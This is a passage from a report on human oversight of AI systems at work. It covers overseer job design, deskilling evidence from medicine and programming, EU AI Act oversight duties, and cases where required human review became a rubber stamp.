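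| What to change | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|
| Mix of tasks | Not tested. Workers who gave repetitive tasks to AI reported less burnout |
| Time allotted | Not tested. Workers with heavy oversight reported more strain |
| Control over what to review | Tried with eight tutors for about three weeks, and seven valued it |
| Feedback | Tried with the same tutors, who wanted it more often |
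| Contact with colleagues | Tried with the same tutors, who liked it, but their ratings for contact with others mostly did not rise |
| Authority to stop the system | Not tested |

**Mix of tasks.** Armstrong and Shah recommend starting with the tasks that workers want to get rid of, because companies met resistance when they used AI for work that people enjoyed. Sharing oversight among people who have other things to do also seems sensible. The tutors could put up with a dull task partly because it was a small part of their week.

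In the grading workshops, participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers. If a proper check takes a minute, 62 answers will go unchecked. An employer who sets such a limit should say which answers to skip. Otherwise, conscientious staff will try to check them all and feel they have failed.

**Control over what to review.** Tutors found the work more interesting when they chose their own cases, but people who choose what interests them may never look at the dull cases, where errors can go unnoticed for months. One compromise is to assign part of the work at random. If two of each tutor's five weekly conversations were assigned this way, eight tutors would review 192 random conversations in twelve weeks, enough to estimate roughly how often the assistant makes mistakes. Tutors would still choose most of their own work.

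The tutors wanted feedback on how good their reviews were and what had changed because of them. Planted errors can show how good the reviews are, but only the people who run the system can tell the tutors what changed.

Talking with colleagues about difficult cases makes the work less lonely and helps overseers agree on a standard. It can also spread one person's mistake to everyone else, so overseers should record their own judgment before they discuss a case.

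**Authority to stop the system.** The tutors could comment on the assistant but couldn't switch it off or hold back an answer. The closest they had to that power was the messaging feature, which one tutor said gave them more authority to judge where the assistant was going wrong. A tutor who can stop the assistant could protect the next student from a mistake, but a needless stop could leave students without help the night before a deadline. A narrower power would limit that harm, such as letting any tutor switch off the assistant for one exercise until the lecturer has looked at it.

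## Do overseers keep the skill that checking requires?

A tutor who can switch off an AI learning assistant still has to know enough statistics to notice when its answer is wrong. Tutors learned statistics by solving exercises themselves. If an AI had solved the exercises for them, they might never have learned enough to check it. The same problem can arise in any job where people gain the expertise to check the work by doing it themselves, and an AI now does it.

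There is good evidence that checking requires expertise. In a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an AI gave wrong diagnoses with convincing explanations. Laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%, while physicians' held steady, and resistance to bad advice rose with clinical experience. Expertise doesn't protect completely, though, since wrong suggestions also misled the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study.

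Deskilling can mean that an expert loses a skill or that a beginner never gains it. Only the expert can compare their work with how they used to do it.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a tool in late 2021 and used it on some days but not on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of these non-AI colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

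The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. The centres had room for more patients mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, and the new patients may have differed from the earlier ones. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, so part of the drop could be a return to normal after a lucky period.

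With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This is also below the earlier 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered both later rates.

Even if the AI caused the drop, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have searched less carefully because they had become used to waiting for the AI's marks. Budzyń and colleagues suggest a similar explanation and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used AI. An employer might be able to correct a lapse in attention quickly, while a lost skill would need retraining.

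A later Norwegian trial found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
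| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, they did about as well as they had before using it, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. They had neither lost skill nor learned anything measurable from the AI. Experienced doctors' results hardly changed, but the margin of error allows a fall to about 23%. The AI hadn't helped them, so they may never have relied on it.

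Results from Japan look better still. A letter in the journal Endoscopy, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), discusses a three-year study in which adenoma detection improved and stayed higher even when doctors weren't using AI. But the letter notes that doctors found more than twice as much invasive cancer in the group without AI, and suggests that the AI may distract them with trivial growths.

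In October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* reported finding direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence that AI deskills experienced doctors is therefore thin, and the Norwegian trial weakens it further.

Aviation has a longer record. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a manual approach. In other research the paper cites, pilots who relied on automation kept their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This is a bad sign for overseers, whose work is mostly thinking.

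### A year in radiation oncology

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year with 42 staff of a North American hospital system that had begun using AI to draft radiation treatment plans. Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly. But one senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." A dosimetrist (a specialist who designs the plans) who used to draft three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two.

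By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower or worse at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, they managed it but took longer than they used to.

This is weak evidence of how much skill they lost, because the exercise was informal and had no comparison group. It is better evidence that a loss could go unnoticed, since the hospital's usual measures were all improving. An administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" There might not be one if the AI always worked and the plans stayed good, but the staff worried about what would happen if the AI failed.

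### Learning with AI

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence about beginners. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Programmers who used AI scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those who didn't, and they did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The difference in scores was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill an overseer needs most. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them this skill.

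Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the AI. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took about two and a half minutes longer. These groups are tiny. The programmers also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show how much either group would remember months later.

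Larger experiments with simpler tasks found similar effects. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted AI did 48% better during mathematics practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fractions with or without AI. When the researchers took the AI away without warning, people who had been using it solved fewer of the remaining problems and gave up more easily.

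A manager who sees only assisted work will probably not notice if overseers lose the skill needed to check it. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people performed better with AI than they did afterwards without it.

Beginners also have trouble judging what an AI tells them. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), 111 medical students answered 25 exam-style questions with correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones made no significant difference. According to EndoAI (2026), students without explanations got 21% right and those with correct explanations 23%. Such questions usually have about five options, so these scores are close to what guessing would produce. The trial shows that people who know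 very little about a subject are poor checkers, but it didn't test whether AI had kept the students from learning.

### Do people still need these skills?

In a reply to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some of what looks like deskilling is "skill reallocation". If an AI reliably spots polyps, a doctor can give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each polyp. They compare this to calculators and autopilot. The argument is reasonable, but they offer no data showing that the doctors in Poland became better at anything else.

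Whether a lost skill matters depends on what the overseer has to do. An overseer who takes over when the AI fails must be able to do the whole task, while one who only checks its output may need less skill. If checking no longer improves the results, as in the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol on fact-checking, the skill is worth keeping only for cases the AI can't handle or for when the AI is unavailable.

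AI can also teach. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, cite a study in which students learned more from an AI tutor than from active learning in class, and note that students in Bastani's study did not do worse in the exam if their AI gave hints instead of answers. The evidence from workplaces is weaker. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI did better in later independent work, but the study compared only six doctors and didn't assign them to training at random. The larger Norwegian trial found no lasting gain. In customer support, however, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that workers learned from their AI assistant.

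Another hope is that people will become experts by reviewing, because an overseer sees far more cases than someone who does each one by hand. None of the studies here tests this directly. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the AI group fell behind least on reading code and most on debugging it, which hints that reading an AI's work may teach people to follow it but not to find its errors. To learn this way, reviewers would also need feedback, which many overseers never get.

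### How much skill to keep in reserve

Even a well-run organisation may let skills fade. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff look for errors with an automated checker that sometimes breaks down. Practice without the checker keeps staff skilled but reduces output, and the organisation chooses the amount of practice that minimises its total expected costs, including the harm from missed errors. The table shows the share of errors caught in their simulation.

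| | While the checker works | When it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest checker | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Best checker | 99.3% | 21.5% |

With the best checker, manual practice is no longer worth its cost, so the organisation stops paying for it. Over the long run, including breakdowns, the organisation still misses only 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% with the weakest checker. Dropping practice is therefore better for productivity and average safety but worse for safety during a breakdown. Requiring the organisation to be able to catch at least half of all errors during a breakdown would raise its costs by about 15%.

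These percentages depend on assumptions about how fast skills fade and how often the checker fails, and few employers have measured either. But the reason for the result is plausible, because a better tool makes human skill less useful on ordinary days.

Retraining people after a breakdown begins may be too late. Suppose skill fades by 10% a month and new training takes four months to help. By the fourth month, staff have 0.9³, or about 73%, of the skill they started with, so they would need to start with about 37% more than the minimum to stay above it. An organisation that can safely pause the work needs a smaller reserve of skill. It can also have staff flag more cases during a breakdown. In the simulation, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the share of errors caught from 21.5% to 50.6%.

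### What practice costs

The simplest countermeasure is to do some of the work without AI. One of the radiation specialists made at least one plan a week this way. The cost depends on how much time the AI normally saves:

extra working time = share done by hand × (time by hand ÷ time with AI − 1)

| Effect of AI on the time per case | Extra time if staff do 5% of cases by hand |
|---|---|
| 15% less time, as in radiation planning | 0.9% |
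| Half the time | 5% |
| A tenth of the time | 45% |

The more time AI saves, the more time workers therefore lose when they practice on real work without it. Short exercises make more sense when that loss is large. Gan and Gan cite evidence that simulation with deliberate practice can teach specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training.

Working without AI can also worsen results. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points, though they suspect such trials overstate the benefit. If the gain is that large, doing 50 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI would leave about four more patients with undetected adenomas.

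Some industries already require practice. Gan and Gan describe American rules under which a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence. For an overseer with a 40-hour week, seven 8-hour shifts of manual work a quarter would take up about 11% of working time. Employers also need to record the practice. The American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, but an audit three years later found that the regulator lacked a good way to tell how often they did.

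**Rotation** between doing and checking follows the same arithmetic. If AI halves the time per case and a team does a fifth of its cases by hand, the work takes 20% longer than if the team used AI for every case. Rotation also breaks up the monotony of checking, but none of these studies measured whether it preserves skill.

How much productivity beginners lose by working without AI depends on the job. The loss was small in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, where the AI saved no significant time, although today's coding agents might save much more. It would be larger in customer support, where less experienced workers gained the most from AI. An employer may also be tempted to skip the training and hire experts from elsewhere, which works only if some other employers still train beginners.

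An easier option is to let beginners keep the AI but show them how they are using it. Maier and colleagues had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an AI that gave full answers only on request. Some saw regular feedback on how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they asked for a full answer and raised their scores on a later test without AI. Awarding more points for working with less help had no measurable effect. The feedback takes little time to read, but nobody knows whether it would work as well for employees with deadlines.

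**Planted errors** let people practise finding mistakes without giving up AI. In the earlier example, planting 15 errors per 1,000 outputs adds about 1.5% to the reading, plus the time to create and remove the errors. This practice suits someone who only checks, but it won't preserve a dosimetrist's ability to write a plan from scratch.

Planted errors can also show whether skill is fading, if people sometimes look for them without AI. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 correct cases can reveal a large shortfall in skill but not a small decline. At three minutes a case, that test would take each person ten hours, so an employer might do better to give everyone a shorter test and pool the results.

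## Does requiring a human check make AI use safer?

The two articles on human oversight in the European Union's AI Act list the abilities and powers an overseer should have, but they let the employer decide how many cases each person handles. An employer can plant errors to test whether its overseers still catch mistakes, but the articles don't require this. A required check can therefore be anything from a careful review to a signature, and only a careful review is likely to make AI use safer.

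### What the law requires

The AI Act's oversight duties cover high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and the courts. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the duties for providers, the companies that develop these systems. They must design each system so that the overseer can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
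- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them.

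Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

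The same regulation weakened a more general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum time per case, no maximum caseload and no minimum rate for catching errors. Article 26 expressly lets deployers organise their own resources. An organisation could train its overseers and give them a stop button, but assign them more cases than they can read. A court might decide that they lacked the "necessary support", but the text is unclear on this. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since physicians trained in AI still scored lower when the AI's advice contained planted errors.

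Spatola (2026) points out in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is becoming the default safeguard for government use of AI in the United States. In Montana, *Required review* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) requires "a human in an appropriate responsible position" to review any recommendation or decision an AI system produces for a government body if it could affect a person's rights or duties. The reviewer can reject or change it, but the law doesn't specify what the reviewer must know or examine.

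A 2025 New York law was more specific. It defines meaningful human review as review by people who understand the tool's risks and limits, are trained in it and have the authority to change the decision, according to the bill on the New York State Senate website. A later State Senate bill proposed repealing parts of that law. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require developers of systems that influence decisions on matters such as jobs, housing or public benefits to give the organisations that use them instructions for human review, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

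### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose a test that applies to any of these laws. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions. Each condition raises questions about the overseer's job.

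| Condition | What the overseer needs | Questions about the job |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that would really prevent the harm | Can the overseer stop an output before it takes effect? Does anyone act on their objections? |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the system, the case and the possible actions | How many minutes does a case get? Can the overseer see the evidence as well as the AI's answer? |
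| Self-control | The ability to pay attention, decide and act on the decision | How long is the shift? How often does anything happen? |
| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce risk, with due regard for other people's interests | Does refusing an output mean extra work or a missed target? Does the overseer gain from approving? |

A stop button gives no causal power if it doesn't work or works for only a fraction of a second. Someone who watches a fleet of driverless cars may lose self-control, in the sense of control over their own attention, simply because the job is too dull for anyone to concentrate on.

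The questions about intentions are the easiest to overlook. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both hire the best candidates and correct unfairness in an AI's ranking. If the only way to correct it is to interview people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. They also warn that overseers who have to file a report after each override may let an output stand even when they think it is wrong.

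The AI Act covers the first two conditions fairly well, by requiring that overseers can override and stop a system and that they understand it. Sterz and colleagues find little in it about intentions, apart from the effect of fines. An employer could therefore meet most of the requirements listed in Article 14 while paying overseers by the number of cases they approve.

Faas and colleagues connect the four conditions to work design. For example, feedback and a clear role help an overseer know enough to do the work, and a satisfying job may make them want to do it well. They acknowledge that a better interface can't stop someone with bad intentions.

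The conditions make a good checklist, but they don't predict how many errors a person will catch. Whether they are met depends largely on what counts as "sufficient". The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had the images and the authority to disagree with the AI, yet on average its predictions didn't make them more accurate. They may have lacked sufficient knowledge of when the AI was wrong, but the theory can't be tested if every missed error counts as proof that a condition wasn't met. An organisation still has to measure the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

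### How a required check can protect a bad system

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, some stressed human discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green objects to all of them, arguing that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for and that the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to use. The first objection fits much of the evidence in earlier sections.

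Green's main example is a 2016 case, *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. The state's supreme court allowed judges, when sentencing, to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning about the tool's problems and relied on judges' discretion. It also ruled that the score could inform a sentence but not determine it, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

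Green points out that if the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change some sentences, the worries about its accuracy remain. Judges' discretion may not help either. Studies from several parts of the United States found that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial and tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

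Some guidance on preventing rubber-stamping relies on how often people disagree with the system. If they almost never do, regulators may treat the decisions as fully automated. But a low override rate can mean either that nobody is checking or that the AI is usually right. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and a manager expects staff to override 5% of the decisions. Staff must then override 50 decisions, and at least 40 of those overrides will replace a right answer with a wrong one. Planted errors are a better test because they show whether people override the AI when it is wrong.

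Green would require agencies to explain in writing why a system is suitable and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then review both before the agency could use the system. This is sensible for decisions about liberty or benefits. However, it would be slow, and test results for one version may not hold for the next.

Green also argues that effective oversight could make matters worse by making it harder to oppose a system that is unjust even when accurate, such as mass surveillance. That is a reason to decide first whether to use the system at all, but it doesn't justify poor oversight.

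### Who takes the blame

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the system and of the people who chose it.

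Green applies the same idea to the first known American arrest caused by a false facial-recognition match. Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of the match, which was clearly wrong. All three companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department's leaders had chosen it despite opposition, even though such technology was known to be less accurate on Black faces and Detroit had the largest share of Black residents of any American city.

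The detective is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because the police could have looked for other evidence before arresting anyone. But Sterz and colleagues allow for shared responsibility, so the detective's failure to investigate doesn't excuse the people who bought the system. Punishing only the detective would leave the next one with the same tool and perhaps the same workload.

The AI Act would require more in such a case. Once Article 26 applies, police won't be allowed to base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on a facial-recognition search of recorded images. Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but national lawmakers can exempt the police from this if they consider the second check disproportionate.

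Sterz and colleagues define overseers as morally responsible for the result only if they have causal power, knowledge and self-control. Overseers seem to see it similarly. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash than those who had a choice. This is evidence of how overseers feel, but employers and courts may still blame them.

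### Reviews that took 1.2 seconds

A required human review can be cursory. In 2023, ProPublica reported on internal records from the American health insurer Cigna. Software picked out claims in which the test or treatment didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

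Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool rather than AI, and that patients had received their treatment before the review. But a denial could still leave them with the bill. When one patient appealed the denial of a blood test, an outside reviewer found that the test had been medically necessary.

The doctors had the expertise to judge a claim and the authority to approve it, but nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. At that speed, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, whereas at three minutes each they would take 15,000 hours, or the full-time work of more than 40 doctors for those two months. The report doesn't establish how many of the denials were wrong. Many may have been correct, but even then the doctors' signatures added almost nothing to the software's accuracy.

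Human review can also fail even when people have time to check. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the computer's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

### A check that caught errors

The best example of a successful check in Green's paper comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a predictive risk score to help them decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In a 2020 evaluation, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff overrode many of the scores that were wrong.

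They did so even though the county requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval for overrides, the kind of extra work that Sterz and colleagues expect to discourage people. The evaluation didn't compare results with and without that rule, so staff might have caught more errors without it, or they might have made more needless overrides.

This is good evidence that people can catch a system's errors in real work where a wrong score can lead to a needless investigation of a family or leave a child in danger. It is weaker evidence of how much harm the staff prevented, because it doesn't show what would have happened to the children if staff had followed the wrong scores. The staff may have succeeded partly because they had their own information about each report and didn't have to judge the score by itself.

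Human checks also prevented some harm in the British breast-screening study. Readers spared women unnecessary further tests by overruling the AI's false alarms, though they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

### What a person adds when accuracy doesn't rise

Defenders of human oversight can accept that people often fail to improve average accuracy and still want a person involved, partly because a person can deal with a case nobody foresaw. Green explains that officials need discretion because general rules don't fit every case, and that an algorithm following fixed rules can't adapt to a new situation. Current language models can adapt better because they can read a letter explaining unusual circumstances, but they can still misjudge it or lack a fact that a caseworker knows. A person helps only if the unusual case reaches them and they have time to notice what is unusual about it.

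Human reviewers can also hear appeals. The person affected can supply facts that the system never had, so the reviewer doesn't need to be better than the AI at judging the original file. Appeals also focus reviewers' time on disputed decisions. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know they can appeal or can't afford to. If an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 10% appeal, 900 wrong refusals stand even if every appeal succeeds. Agencies therefore also need to check a sample of undisputed decisions.

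The third reason is that somebody should answer for a decision. A person who loses a benefit can reasonably expect an official to explain why and to correct a mistake. The official needs to understand the case and have the power to change the outcome, so it isn't enough to sign a decision without reading it.

These are good reasons to have people available, but they don't justify a human check on every case. Such a check can also make results worse, as in the fact-checking estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agency might accept some loss of accuracy where a decision depends on values as well as facts, but that loss would be hard to justify for a routine calculation. Green makes a similar distinction and would let a trustworthy algorithm make most of the decisions that need little discretion.

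### Speed targets and safety duties

An overseer can meet both a speed target and a safety duty only if the target leaves enough time for careful checks. Suppose an overseer has to finish 160 cases in eight hours, which allows three minutes each. If a careful check takes six minutes, the overseer can either hurry through all 160 cases or check 80 carefully.

Suppose the AI gets 16 of the 160 cases wrong (10%), and that a hurried check catches 30% of errors and a careful one 60%. A hurried check of all the cases catches about 5 errors (0.3 × 16), as does a careful check of a random half (0.6 × 8). But an organisation that checks only half can choose the cases where errors are most likely or most harmful. It also has an accurate record of which cases nobody examined. If the law requires a careful check of every case, the organisation needs twice as many overseers or half as many cases.

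Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* explains why employers are tempted to hurry. Another AI output costs very little, while proper accountability takes attention to the particular case. Organisations then appear responsible by adding a human reviewer. The employer saves money, but missed errors mainly harm the people the decisions affect, such as the man in Detroit or patients with unpaid bills. Overseers may also face discipline for missing an error they had no time to find under the target.

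An employer can reduce this conflict by measuring how long a careful check takes before it sets a target, and by counting a rejected output as a finished case. It can also have someone without a production target audit the overseers' work. It should record who set the target and how many minutes the target allowed per case, so that investigators can examine that decision as well as the overseer's after a serious error.
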